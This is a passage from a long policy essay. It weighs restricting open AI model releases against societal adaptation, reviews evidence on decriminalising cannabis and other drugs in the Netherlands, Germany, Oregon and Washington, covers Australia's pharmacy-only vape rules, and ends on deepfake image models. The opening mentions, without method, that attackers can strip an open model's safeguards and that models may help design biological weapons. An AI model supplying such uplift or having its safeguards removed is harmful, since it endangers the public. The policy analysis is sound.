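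In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for this danger had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind much newer closed models in both biology and hacking, according to The Next Web. It had therefore probably passed the level that worried OpenAI, and the buffer for that level was probably over. Kapoor and Narayanan call American spending and legislation on resilience underwhelming. They blame the number of agencies, legislators and local institutions that have to cooperate, whereas the president can restrict a company almost alone.

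### Harms that law and defence do not prevent

A law against harmful use works mainly by punishing people after the harm is done. This may be good enough for ordinary fraud, since the threat of prison deters some people and courts can order repayment. It is less useful when the criminal is in a country that will not prosecute him, and no sentence could make up for a pandemic. Buytaert's exception for catastrophic models is meant for such cases, but his standard of proof may be hard to meet before anyone has caused a catastrophe.

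Some harms also have no good defence. No software update can protect a woman from a classmate who makes fake nude pictures of her, and a new virus may spread before anyone has a vaccine. A Lawfare article predicts that AI trained for biological research will help criminals and hostile states design weapons. Because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, it suggests that the standard for releasing such a model may have to be prohibitively high.

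Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so governments can screen purchases and control dangerous substances whether or not the attacker used AI. These measures would help against amateurs, but they offer less protection against someone who already works in a suitable laboratory and lacks only a piece of knowledge that a model can supply.

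Toner does not promise that adaptation will work. She doubts society will cope if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and she does not extend her argument to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She still prefers adaptation to indefinite restriction because she expects restriction to fail.

However, her approach needs developers to hold back their best models for a while. Stout welcomes the narrowing gap between open and closed models as ordinary competition, but a narrower gap gives defenders less time to prepare. If a company published the weights of the world's most capable model on the day it finished training, there would be almost no buffer. Full legality would allow this, so a government that relied on adaptation would have a reason to delay some releases even if it never permanently banned a model.

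## Whether tolerating possession reduces harm

The argument for partial toleration assumes that a government can stop punishing possession without causing much new harm. The best evidence comes from drug policy. The Netherlands stopped enforcing its cannabis law against users in 1976, and Germany legalised the possession and home growing of cannabis in 2024. In 2021 Oregon and Washington removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug, though Washington did so for only a few months. The American studies count deaths, while the cannabis studies mostly count users, which is an imperfect measure of harm because many people use cannabis without much trouble.

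### Dutch cannabis use before and after the coffeeshops spread

Under the Dutch policy of 1976, the authorities left people alone if they had or sold up to 30 grams of cannabis, which was at least three months' supply for most users. The limit fell to 5 grams in 1995. MacCoun and Reuter collected surveys of young Dutch people from 1970 to 1996 to see how cannabis use had changed. Most of these surveys asked whether someone had ever tried cannabis, which is a crude measure because it counts a person who tried it once the same as a daily user.

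Cannabis use was already falling slightly before 1976, and the new policy made little or no difference for about seven years, after which use climbed. Among 18- to 20-year-olds, the share who had ever tried cannabis rose from 15 per cent in 1984 to 44 per cent in 1996, and the share who had used it in the past month rose from 8.5 to 18.5 per cent.

MacCoun and Reuter explain the delay between the 1976 change and its first apparent effect on cannabis use in 1984 by pointing out that the policy kept changing in practice. Depenalisation came first, and commercialisation followed in the 1980s as the coffeeshops spread and postcards, posters and adverts in counter-cultural magazines made the drug look glamorous. They think commercialisation raised use, although depenalisation had not.

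They checked this idea against places that strictly banned both possession and sale. Between 1984 and 1992, use fell among American high-school seniors, stayed roughly flat in Oslo, and was flat or falling in Stockholm, Hamburg, Denmark, Canada and Australia. Only Helsinki had a clear increase like the Dutch one. After 1992, however, use also rose sharply in the United States, Norway, Canada and Britain, so the later part of the Dutch increase probably had other causes. The case against commercialisation therefore depends on evidence from about eight years in one country.

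Abraham, Cohen and Beukenhorst (2001), in *Comparative cannabis use data*, disputed even the increase over those eight years. The figures of 15 and 44 per cent come from a survey of schools that mostly teach 12- to 18-year-olds, and a 20-year-old still at such a school is not typical of the age group. Abraham and colleagues preferred random samples of all 18- to 20-year-olds. In the national sample, 17 per cent had tried cannabis in 1989 and 14 per cent in 1993. In Amsterdam the share rose from 34 per cent in 1987 to 44 per cent in 1997, a much smaller increase than in the school survey.

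The objection to the school survey is sound, and the choice of sample makes a large difference. For 1992, MacCoun and Reuter report 34.5 per cent for Dutch people aged about 18, while the national sample has 20 per cent for those aged 18 to 20. But the alternative figures start too late to replace the school survey. Coffeeshops had already spread across Amsterdam by 1988, so a national series that begins in 1989 would miss any jump in use while they were opening. Dutch use may well have risen in the mid-1980s, but probably by less than the school survey suggests.

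By 2011 MacCoun had himself come to a milder conclusion, using data that included years when the number of coffeeshops was falling. Cannabis use had risen and fallen with the number of shops, but only modestly. The shops did not seem to make people use cannabis more heavily or for longer, although more people received treatment for cannabis problems than elsewhere in Europe. Use was also lower than he would have expected in an unrestricted market, perhaps because the ban on production kept prices high.

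Ontario is a more recent test of the same distinction. When Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, the province at first restricted the retail market, then allowed many more shops and products. Myran, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Emergency Department Visits for Cannabis Hyperemesis Syndrome*, studied a condition that causes severe vomiting in some heavy users. Emergency visits for it rose 13-fold over seven and a half years. The researchers found an increase associated with the expansion of the market, but none associated with legalisation itself.

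*Cannabis-Involved Traffic Injury Emergency Department Visits After Cannabis Legalization and Commercialization* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023), a second Ontario study, found the same pattern in road injuries, though it included only 426 cases. The expansion also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people drove and used drugs. These studies are useful because they measure injuries and illness directly, but they cannot show how much of the increase the shops caused.

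### Whether coffeeshops kept buyers away from hard drugs

The coffeeshops did separate the cannabis market from the market for hard drugs in a direct sense. In a national survey that MacCoun and Reuter cite, 48 per cent of people who had used cannabis in the past year bought it in coffeeshops, and only 0.7 per cent bought it from strangers on the street. Four of 216 experienced users interviewed in Amsterdam said that a coffeeshop sold cocaine, and one knew of a shop that sold heroin.

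It is harder to show that this kept people from trying hard drugs. About 22 per cent of people in Amsterdam who had ever used cannabis had also tried cocaine, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. For heroin the figures were 4 and 3 per cent, a difference too small to mean anything. Amsterdam and the United States differ in many ways besides coffeeshops, so the gap for cocaine is only suggestive. MacCoun's 2011 comparison with other European countries gave some further support, since the link between using cannabis and using cocaine or amphetamines looked somewhat weaker in the Netherlands.

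Coffeeshops could also undo some of this benefit by attracting more cannabis users. If they caused the whole difference between 33 and 22 per cent but also increased the number of cannabis users by half, just as many people would go on to try cocaine as before. MacCoun and Reuter therefore suggested that home growing might work better than coffeeshops for this purpose too.

### Germany's legal possession without shops

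Germany has come fairly close to trying this. Since 1 April 2024, adults have been allowed to possess limited amounts of cannabis, grow up to three plants at home, and join non-commercial growers' associations that supply their members. Ordinary shops still cannot sell cannabis for recreational use. The law envisaged trials of regulated sales, but the government had not approved any by April 2026, according to Green (2026), in *EKOCAN Report Refutes Claims By German Cannabis Opponents*, an article on a cannabis industry website.

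The law also requires an independent evaluation, which researchers at three universities are due to finish in April 2028. Manthey, Kalke and colleagues (2026) published their second interim report, *Evaluation des Konsumcannabisgesetzes (EKOCAN)*, on the law's second anniversary. For part of it, the researchers tested sewage in 15 cities, before and after the reform, for a by-product of cannabis's main active ingredient that users excrete. They found no significant short-term change across 3,239 measurements, according to *Germany's Cannabis Reform Shows No Signs of Harm its Critics Predicted* (2026) in the trade publication Business of Cannabis.

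Sewage testing has an advantage over surveys because people may be more willing to admit using a drug once it is legal. But it measures only a city's total cannabis use. If some people quit while others used more, the total could stay the same even though the number of people with serious problems had grown.

Surveys of young people also show little immediate change. Orth, Eckhardt and Nitzsche (2026), in *One year after partial legalisation in Germany*, compared telephone surveys from 2023 and 2025. The 2025 survey reached 7,001 people aged 12 to 25. Past-year cannabis use fell from 6.1 to 4.6 per cent among girls under 18, from 7.4 to 7.2 per cent among boys under 18, and from 19.4 to 18.8 per cent among women aged 18 to 25, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

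Use did rise significantly among men aged 18 to 25, from 26.9 to 31.6 per cent. Orth and colleagues attribute this to a trend that began long before the law, since the figure was 14.8 per cent in 2008. This is plausible, particularly because the 2023 figure was unusually low, so part of the increase may be a return to the trend. However, the trend does not rule out a small additional effect from legalisation.

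In *Short-term effects of cannabis legalisation in Germany on driving under the influence*, Schranz, Knoche-Becker and colleagues (2026) compared Germany with Austria, where possession and growing remained illegal. Cannabis use rose by a similar amount in both countries, which suggests that legalisation did not cause the rise in Germany. The share of regular users who drove under the influence did not appear to increase. The study covers only the first months after legalisation, when few growers' associations had opened.

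In *Cannabis Use Largely Stable Following Partial Legalization*, Bindler and Stoica (2026) examined the police, survey and sewage data independently of the official evaluation and also found no systematic short-term change in cannabis use. Cannabis prices stayed largely stable. Cocaine and methamphetamine were becoming more common, but these increases appeared to follow separate trends.

The reform changed where people get cannabis much more than how many people use it. The share of surveyed users who said they mainly grew their own rose from 5.4 per cent in early 2024 to 21.4 per cent by late 2025. Friends and acquaintances were still the most common source, at 35.2 per cent, and some of what they shared came from illegal sellers. The growers' associations have contributed very little. Only 366 had been approved by October 2025, and Newsweed's *EKOCAN report* (2026) cites the evaluation's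 estimate that they could have supplied at most 3.5 per cent of users that year.

### A commercial market through prescriptions

Germany's ban on cannabis shops did not prevent commercial sales. A companion reform made medical cannabis much easier to prescribe, and online platforms began arranging prescriptions, often without the patient meeting a doctor. Up to 200 tonnes of medical cannabis were available in 2025. The evaluation had earlier estimated Germany's total demand, medical and recreational, at 670 to 823 tonnes a year, so the medical supply may now equal a quarter or more of that demand.

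Some of these platforms clearly pursue recreational customers. Newsweed reports that the evaluators found social media promotions with discount codes and memes, and concluded that many platforms were probably breaking the law against advertising prescription medicines. Germany is therefore no longer a clean test of allowing possession without commercial promotion. If use rises over the next few years, researchers will have to work out whether home growing or the prescription platforms caused it.

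The prescription market may already be affecting health. The April report found no major increase in hospital admissions, but a separate nationwide study by members of the same team did. The researchers examined more than 70,000 admissions and found more cases of acute cannabis poisoning and psychosis after the reform, according to the medical news site DocCheck. They suspect high-potency medical cannabis contributed. The evaluation had already recommended that lawmakers consider limiting the strength of cannabis flowers that doctors can freely prescribe.

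### Objections from doctors and police

Three German medical societies, including the main psychiatric association, DGPPN, think the evaluation was too reassuring. In a joint statement, *Evaluation des Konsumcannabisgesetzes* (DGPPN, 2026), they argue that some of the evaluation's main surveys took place just before or just after the law changed and therefore cannot show what happens once a new market is established. The public debate before legalisation may also have influenced use, which makes it hard to choose a baseline. The societies expect new survey data in 2027 and think a reliable judgement will take at least five years, and more likely ten.

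They are also concerned about who is using cannabis. The evaluation found signs that harmful and dependent use had risen slightly, even though the total number of users was fairly stable. A small increase in heavy users may matter much more for health services than a large increase in people who try the drug once. The societies also cite *The Frequency of Psychotic Disorders Since the Legalization of Cannabis in Germany* (Greiner, Jäger and colleagues, 2025), which found more cannabis-related psychoses at six clinics in Bavarian Swabia after legalisation. A before-and-after comparison of a few clinics is weak evidence alone, but the later national study of admissions points in the same direction.

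The societies are right that nobody can yet say what the reform's long-term effects will be, but their criticism is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the early data. The 2025 youth survey took place more than a year after the change, and the sewage measurements and the Austrian comparison do not depend on the surveys the societies criticise. Together, this evidence makes a large, immediate surge in use unlikely.

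Legalisation also removed a way of reaching young people with drug problems. Police and courts used to send many of them to short courses run by addiction counsellors. In Bavaria, only 13 of 38 sites offering one such programme were still active in April 2025. Professionals told the evaluators that hardly anyone attends voluntarily and that many young people now seek help only after developing serious problems.

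Most of the more than 2,000 police officers the evaluators surveyed took a negative view of how the law affected their work against organised crime. Officers used to start larger investigations from possession cases, for example by searching a user's phone to find the dealer. That is now harder, and the law has also restricted some undercover methods.

Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, accused the evaluators of ignoring the security authorities and said the black market was booming. Jörg Kinzig, who leads the legal part of the evaluation, rejected this in an interview that Cannabis Law Report translated. He agreed that dealers had become harder to prosecute, but said home growing and medical cannabis were displacing illegal sales. German customs had seized record amounts in 2025, but so had authorities in several other European countries. Kinzig thought the most likely cause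 was surplus production in places such as the United States and Thailand.

### Oregon and Washington

Oregon tried a much riskier version of the policy. Voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020. From 1 February 2021, it ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug, but selling drugs remained a crime. People caught with heroin or methamphetamine received a ticket instead of being arrested. The measure also moved millions of dollars into treatment, housing and services meant to reduce overdoses.

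In February 2021, in *State v. Blake*, Washington State's supreme court struck down the state's law against drug possession because it punished even people who did not know they had drugs. Legislators made possession a crime again that July, but only a misdemeanour, and encouraged prosecutors to send offenders to treatment.

Overdose deaths then rose sharply in both states, and researchers have disagreed about why. Most have used the synthetic control method. They average the death rates of other states, weighting them so that the average closely matches Oregon's rate before 2021. They then use this average to estimate what Oregon's rate would have been without the new policy.

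The first two studies, both from 2023, reached different conclusions with about a year of data. Noah Spencer, an economist, estimated that Measure 110 caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, a 23 per cent increase. Spruha Joshi and colleagues drew their comparison group from 13 states and found no clear effect in Oregon or Washington.

Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a tiny error in the dose can kill. It spread across the United States from east to west and reached Oregon in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect. An average of states that fentanyl reached earlier or later would not reproduce that shock. Michael Zoorob and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this by measuring fentanyl's spread in each state as the proportion of drug samples in police laboratories that contained it. They summarised their findings for the Cato Institute,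 a libertarian think tank.

They too found that deaths rose after decriminalisation, but the association disappeared when they made this correction. They estimated that Measure 110's effect in 2021 and 2022 was between 289 fewer deaths and 117 more. According to Scientific American, a prediction based only on the spread of fentanyl had Oregon's death rate rising from 11 to 18 per 100,000 between early 2021 and late 2022, which is almost exactly what happened.

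Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, estimating that decriminalisation caused about 1,186 deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington between 2021 and 2023.

| Study | Period after the change | How it dealt with fentanyl | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | 2021 | Did not consider it | 182 more deaths | More deaths |
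| Joshi and colleagues | To March 2022 | Limited check | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Zoorob and colleagues | To end of 2022 | Share of all drug samples | Between 289 fewer and 117 more deaths | No clear effect |
| Hall and colleagues | To end of 2023 | Several measures | 1,186 more deaths | 1,895 more deaths |

The extra year of data cannot explain the gap between the two latest studies, so at least one of them must be substantially wrong. If Zoorob and colleagues' upper estimate for 2021 and 2022 were right, more than 1,000 of the additional Oregon deaths would have occurred in 2023, when the state had roughly 1,800 overdose deaths in total.

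### Why the measure of fentanyl matters

Police laboratories test the drugs that officers seize, so their figures depend on policing as well as on the drug supply. Suppose a state's laboratories test 1,000 samples a year and find fentanyl in 200 of them, or 20 per cent. The police then stop arresting people for possession, and 500 samples of methamphetamine and other drugs no longer reach the laboratories. The same 200 fentanyl samples now make up 40 per cent of the total, even though the amount of fentanyl on the street has not increased.

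Hall and colleagues think something like this happened in Oregon and Washington, where drug arrests fell sharply. If so, adjusting for fentanyl's share would be a mistake. Decriminalisation would be part of the reason the share rose, so the adjustment would attribute to fentanyl deaths that the policy had caused.

Their alternatives include the number of fentanyl samples per person and fentanyl's share of opioid samples alone. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion article in a conservative magazine, reports that decriminalisation appears to increase deaths with either measure. It also reports that Hall and colleagues found a significant increase even with the original measure when they added another year of data to Zoorob and colleagues' analysis.

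The count per person can also mislead in the other direction. If the amount of fentanyl on the street doubled while the police collected half as many samples, the count would not change. A study that relied on it would miss the spread of fentanyl and attribute the deaths to decriminalisation. Fentanyl's share of opioid samples is a better compromise because it leaves out methamphetamine and cocaine, but it does not measure how strong the fentanyl is.

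Adjusting for fentanyl's share of drug seizures may not fully remove its effect on overdose deaths, because the drug's strength may also matter a great deal. Filter's *Fentanyl's Prevalence in Drug Seizures Not Linked to Drop in OD Deaths* describes a study of the period from mid-2023 to late 2024, when American overdose deaths began to fall. Fentanyl's share of seizures fell from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent, but this accounted for less than a tenth of the decline in deaths. Some researchers think fentanyl had become less pure.

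Evidence from neighbouring states supports both sides. Zoorob and colleagues found that fentanyl surged in the states bordering Oregon at about the same time as in Oregon, which suggests that Measure 110 did not bring it there. But Hall and colleagues found no comparable rise in deaths in California, Nevada or Idaho. Fentanyl alone does not easily explain why it was so much deadlier in Oregon and Washington, the two states that had stopped arresting people for possession.

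The evidence from Washington is also disputed. Zoorob and colleagues point out that deaths there rose faster after the state made possession a crime again, when they should have slowed if decriminalisation was to blame. Their argument would be stronger if the police had resumed making as many arrests as before. The new offence was milder and prosecutors were encouraged to divert people to treatment, so enforcement may have changed less than the law did.

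The newer study makes it harder to argue that decriminalisation had no effect on deaths, because its longer data and its result for neighbouring states are hard to explain otherwise. The figure of more than 3,000 deaths in the two states is much less certain because it depends on separating the policy's effect from that of a drug that arrived in the same months. None of the four studies provides good evidence that decriminalisation saved lives, which was one of Measure 110's main aims.

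In spring 2024, while researchers still disagreed about whether tolerating drug possession reduces harm, Oregon made possession a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Police had complained that they could do little about public drug use, and treatment services had not grown enough to meet demand. The change took effect that September.

Oregon had 1,544 overdose deaths in 2024, 16 per cent fewer than the year before. *Oregon sees a sustained drop in overdose deaths, state health officials say* (Templeton, 2026) reports that the decline matched the national trend and appeared to continue in 2025. The new penalties applied for only the last four months of 2024, so they cannot explain most of that year's improvement. One theory is that overdoses are most common while fentanyl is replacing weaker drugs and fall once users have adapted to it.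 Another is that fentanyl had already killed many of the people most at risk.

### Possession, promotion and supply

The clearest effect of tolerating possession is fewer people punished by the state. According to Green, Germany recorded almost 174,000 cannabis offences in 2023 and just under 62,000 in 2024. Bindler and Stoica call this drop largely a statistical effect because much of what the police used to record is no longer an offence. But avoiding a criminal record is a real benefit for someone who would otherwise have had one. If punishment does more damage than cannabis, as MacCoun and Reuter thought, a policy that punishes fewer people can reduce harm even if use stays the same.

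Ending punishment for cannabis possession does not seem to produce a sudden increase in use. Besides the early Dutch years and Germany, MacCoun and Reuter cite 12 American states and two parts of Australia that reduced penalties for possession without a noticeable rise in use. Oregon is a warning against applying this finding to every drug. A small change in how people use fentanyl can kill many of them, which is unlikely with cannabis.

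Promotion looks riskier than possession, although the Dutch and Canadian evidence has weaknesses. Orth and colleagues note that in Canada and the American states that legalised cannabis, where shops can sell it openly, most studies have found increased use among young adults. Germany has not seen a similar increase so far. However, its prescription platforms suggest that a government needs to watch for new forms of commercial supply as well as ban the obvious ones.

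Tolerating possession is more likely to reduce harm when people have an alternative to the most dangerous sellers, because a law on possession does not make the drugs people buy safer. When Oregon's dealers switched from heroin to fentanyl, their customers no longer had to fear prison but still had no safer legal source. By contrast, a German who grows cannabis at home knows where it came from, and a Dutch coffeeshop customer can avoid street dealers.

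Governments also need to replace the useful things arrests did. Courts sent some German teenagers to counselling, and possession cases led police to larger dealers. Germany removed much of this system before it had a good substitute. Brookings (2024) suggests that police in places with a serious fentanyl problem could focus more on closing open-air drug markets, responding to overdoses and working with treatment services. They could do much of this without going back to punishing everyone who possesses drugs.

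## How restricted supply leaks into unregulated channels

Partial toleration leaves holders alone and mainly restricts sellers, so its results depend on what customers do when the permitted sellers are too expensive or don't stock what they want. Some give up, and others go to unregulated sellers. Goods can also leak the other way, from illegal producers into tolerated shops. Dutch coffeeshops have relied on illegal producers for about fifty years because the law gave them no alternative.

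### The Dutch back door

Dutch coffeeshops sell cannabis openly but buy it illegally. RAND Europe's *Evaluating the controlled cannabis supply chain experiment in the Netherlands* explains that this "back-door problem" makes it hard for officials to check the cannabis's source or quality, and leaves production open to criminals. Tolerating these sales also gave illegal growers several hundred reliable buyers.

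For years Dutch governments refused to regulate cannabis growing, partly because of international agreements. The national association of municipalities revived the debate in 2015, and the coalition that took office in October 2017 announced an experiment with legal supply.

The main phase began on 7 April 2025. About 80 coffeeshops in ten municipalities, including Groningen, Breda and Maastricht, now have to buy all their cannabis from ten licensed growers, who may not supply anyone else. Every plant has a tracking code, and growers, transporters and shops record each step from cultivation to sale.

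Ten other municipalities, including Utrecht, Haarlem and Leiden, have kept the old policy so that researchers can compare the two groups. The experiment ends on 7 April 2029, according to the Dutch government's factsheet *Onderzoek Experiment gesloten coffeeshopketen*. An independent committee should report in summer 2028, and the government plans to take a position on national policy that autumn.

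The Dutch government checked applicants' criminal records to keep former illegal growers out. *High stakes*, a RAND commentary unrelated to the price study of the same name, contrasts this with Vermont, which deliberately made it easy for small illegal growers to join the legal market. The Dutch check makes it less likely that criminals will run the legal chain. But it leaves experienced growers with no lawful way to use their skills, while almost 500 other coffeeshops are still looking for suppliers.

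### Hash shortages and prices

The government launched the experiment once it judged that growers could supply enough cannabis of sufficient quality and variety. It was still unsure about hash, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Background information and experiment design*. Only five of the ten growers could deliver at the launch, according to MMJDaily's *A year in, the Netherlands' cannabis experiment is finding its footing*. Mayors therefore agreed not to enforce the ban on illegal hash until 1 September 2025. They would extend this concession only once, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. For almost five months, shops had to buy their weed legally but could still buy hash from illegal suppliers.

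The first follow-up study, *Onderzoek Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen* (Mennes, Hoorens and colleagues, 2026), compared menus from 134 coffeeshops, half of them in the experiment towns, with menus from before the experiment. It also surveyed 865 coffeeshop customers and used an online questionnaire to ask people about illegal purchases. The table gives average prices per gram.

| | Experiment towns, before | Experiment towns, 2025 | Comparison towns, before | Comparison towns, 2025 |
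|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch-grown weed on menus | €11.55 | €10.09 | €11.23 | €11.04 |
| Hash on menus | €11.67 | €21.12 | €10.62 | €12.65 |
| Weed bought illegally | €6.42 | €5.81 | €6.75 | €6.49 |
| Hash bought illegally | €5.75 | €5.36 | €5.60 | €6.25 |

A method called difference in differences estimates the experiment's effect by subtracting the change in the comparison towns from the change in the experiment towns. The menu price of Dutch-grown weed fell by €1.46 in the experiment towns and by €0.19 in the comparison towns, which suggests that the experiment lowered the price by €1.27. The same calculation suggests that the experiment raised the price of hash by €7.42. Both estimates assume that prices would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns.

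The average price increase for hash looks larger than the increase most customers would have noticed. The averages count every item on a menu equally, however little of it the shop sells, so a few expensive varieties can raise them a lot. The median price of hash rose from €10 to €15 in the experiment towns and stayed at €10 in the comparison towns.

The legal growers also supplied a much wider range of products. The average menu in the experiment towns listed about 11 kinds of weed before the experiment and 34 afterwards, while the average elsewhere rose from about 13 to 16. Almost all coffeeshops in the experiment towns now sell cannabis edibles, up from a third, and two thirds sell vapes, which none had listed before. Regulated hash remained less varied, and customers and shop owners found it did not always match what they were used to.

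A wider range may keep customers from going to dealers, but some of the new products are very strong. Local officials and prevention workers told the researchers that users do not always know how strong these products are or how much to take. They saw no clear sign that more people were having health problems as a result.

### Whether customers went to dealers

The price of hash gave customers a good reason to leave the coffeeshops. In the experiment towns, illegal hash fell from about half the coffeeshop price to about a quarter by late 2025. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because people often buy larger amounts from dealers at a discount. The average amount of hash per illegal purchase also rose in the experiment towns while it fell in the comparison towns, as we would expect if some customers had switched to dealers.

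The other evidence points against a large shift. Mennes and colleagues found no significant change in the number of coffeeshop visitors. Few customers said they bought cannabis illegally, and the share was similar in both groups of towns. But a survey inside a coffeeshop misses anyone who has stopped going there. The survey of illegal purchases includes such people, but it relies on volunteers who answered social media advertisements, so it can't show how large the illegal market is.

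There is also little evidence that cannabis leaked into or out of the legal supply chain. DutchNews.nl's *One year of "legal" Dutch cannabis, with no signs of crime* reports that inspectors visited the growers 46 times and found 42 violations, mostly mistakes in tracking records or weak site security. They issued 19 warnings and four fines of between €1,000 and €20,000. They found no sign that any licensed grower had dealt with the illegal market.

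This is only moderately reassuring, because small leaks would be hard to detect. Inspectors told the researchers that a grower's records often differ from what is on the site. Growers usually blame human error, and inspectors find it hard to tell whether that is true or some of the cannabis has gone elsewhere. The national inspectorate also cannot punish coffeeshops. Municipalities do that, and some inspect much more often than others.

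The most common purchase in the experiment towns also rose from 1 gram to 5 grams, the most a shop may sell to one person in a day, but customers did not report using cannabis more often. They may be stocking up because the price has fallen, or sharing with friends. The researchers note that more cannabis may now be in circulation and plan to look into it.

It is too early to say whether the experiment has changed cannabis use, health, crime or the size of the illegal market. The customer survey ran from September to November 2025, and the ban on illegal hash took effect only on 1 September. In its response to the study, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie bij onderzoek ‘Experiment Gesloten Coffeeshopketen’* (2026), the Dutch government describes this as about three months of exposure and says it cannot yet draw firm conclusions. Even the final results may show little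 about organised crime, since illegal growers who lose 80 coffeeshops as customers can still supply those in the rest of the country.

### Australia's pharmacy-only vapes

Australia has restricted the sale of vapes much more tightly than the Netherlands has restricted cannabis, but it treats people who possess them more leniently. Since July 2024, only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes, with or without nicotine. Legal vapes must be reusable and come in plain packaging, and the only permitted flavours are mint, menthol and tobacco. Quit's *Australia's vaping regulations* adds that customers can buy only a month's supply each month, and that people under 18 need a prescription where state law lets them buy vapes at all.

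In Australia, individuals may possess any vape for personal use, including one from an illegal shop. The TGA, the country's medicines regulator, says it targets commercial dealers and their suppliers. Individuals convicted of these offences face up to seven years in prison and fines of up to A$1.82 million. This arrangement is very close to partial toleration, with pharmacies as the restricted legal channel.

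The government's main aim was to stop teenagers from taking up vaping, and several surveys suggest that fewer now do. Generation Vape's *Turning the Tide on NSW Teen Vaping* (2026) surveyed about 700 people aged 14 to 17 in New South Wales every six months. The share who had ever vaped fell from 28.6 per cent in April 2024 to 20.1 per cent in October 2025. (The report's discussion gives the first figure as 29.6 per cent, which does not match its own data.) The share who had vaped at least 100 times fell from 6.4 to 2.6 per cent.

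Some of this decline may not be real. Someone who has vaped can't become someone who never has, so the share who have ever vaped can fall only as older teenagers leave the age group and younger ones join. Yet most of the decline came in the first six months, when only about an eighth of the group would have been replaced. For turnover alone to explain it, the share who had ever vaped would have to be more than 50 percentage points higher among those leaving than among those joining, and nobody who stayed in the group could have started vaping. Differences between the samples probably account for part of the drop, or teenagers may have become less willing to admit to vaping.

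Surveys of current use avoid this problem. The University of Sydney's *New data shows just 5.6 percent of Australians now smoke daily* (2026) reports that, in a national survey, current vaping among people aged 18 to 24 fell from 20.6 per cent in 2022–23 to 14 per cent in 2025. AIHW, the national health statistics agency, runs the survey. Its *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* reports that daily vaping among people aged 14 and over barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.6 per cent. The decline may therefore be mostly among young people who vaped occasionally.

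*Australia's unique vaping reforms* (2026) found that current vaping in South Australia fell from 6.1 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024. It fell most among people aged 15 to 29 who had never used tobacco, from 17 to 5.5 per cent, although the 2023 figure could plausibly have been between 9 and 25 per cent. This is the group the policy was meant to protect, since they had no smoking habit to replace.

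None of these studies can separate the effect of the sales ban from the effects of other measures. New South Wales ran advertising campaigns and school lessons about vaping at the same time, and the ban covered the whole country, so no Australian state could serve as a comparison.

### The size of the illegal vape market

Almost all the vapes Australians buy are still illegal. Australia's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner (2025) estimated that illegal products made up 95.7 per cent of the market in 2024–25 and were worth A$1.6 billion. The figure comes from a survey of 4,000 nicotine users in March 2025. It counts a vape as illegal if it was disposable, had a banned flavour or came from somewhere other than a pharmacy.

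Trade figures also suggest that the legal market is tiny. Companies lawfully imported 523,531 vapes that year, while the authorities seized 7.5 million vaping products. Tobacco Reporter's *Australia's Pharmacy-Only Vape Law Backfires* cites a newspaper's claim that only one sale in 1,700 was legal and that fewer than 700 of the country's 5,900 pharmacies stocked vapes. The one-in-1,700 ratio combines pharmacists' reported sales with an estimate of illegal sales, and implies a far smaller legal share than the commissioner's survey. Tobacco Reporter is also a trade publication for an industry the law hurts.

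In June 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics published a broader estimate based on nicotine traces in sewage. AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market* reports that the illegal share of all nicotine consumed rose from 12 per cent in 2017 to 80 per cent in 2025. The method cannot separate cigarettes from vapes or nicotine pouches, as UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, points out. Australia's very high tobacco taxes have created a huge market in illegal cigarettes, so the 80 per cent figure is poor evidence about the vape law.

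| Finding | Who produced it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 14 to 17 in New South Wales who had ever vaped fell from 28.6 to 20.1 per cent | A cancer charity and university researchers, with government funding | Online surveys |
| Current vaping at ages 18 to 24 fell from 20.6 to 14 per cent | National health statistics agency | Household survey |
| Current vaping in South Australia fell from 6.1 to 4.2 per cent | Academic researchers | Annual state surveys |
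| 95.7 per cent of the vape market is illegal | Government commissioner | Survey of nicotine users |
| 80 per cent of nicotine consumed is illegal | National statistics agency | Sewage analysis |

Vape use can fall while the illegal share of sales becomes very large, because that share mainly reflects how unattractive the legal option is. Suppose people buy 100 vapes a week, of which 60 are illegal. A new law then halves total sales to 50, of which 48 are illegal. The illegal share has risen from 60 to 96 per cent, even though people are buying fewer illegal vapes as well as fewer legal ones.

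Australia deliberately makes legal vapes unattractive. The commissioner does not think price drives the illegal market, because the legal and illegal products are too different to compare. Someone who wants a disposable, fruit-flavoured vape cannot get one from a pharmacy at any price. Most people who vape use products that nobody has checked, which would disappoint a government that wanted smokers to switch to quality-controlled vapes. The commissioner's report mentions overdoses from illegal vapes that contained nitazenes, which are extremely strong opioids.

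Enforcement has not made vapes scarce either. In October 2025, about 85 per cent of the New South Wales teenagers who had taken more than a few puffs said it was easy to get a vape, almost the same as in April 2024. The share who said it was "very easy" fell from 53 to 39 per cent, though only 82 teenagers answered this question in the later survey. A modest inconvenience may discourage someone who is merely curious, even if regular users can easily get around it.

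### AI models after a platform removes them

The closest AI equivalent to closing a shop is removing a model from the platform that distributes it. Casper and colleagues think this can make a model much less accessible even though copies survive. Image models that imitate real people are a useful test of this claim.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) identifies almost 35,000 models that users had adapted to produce pictures of a particular person. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and the rest were on Hugging Face. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Ninety-six per cent depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models' descriptions suggested that their makers intended them for sexual images.

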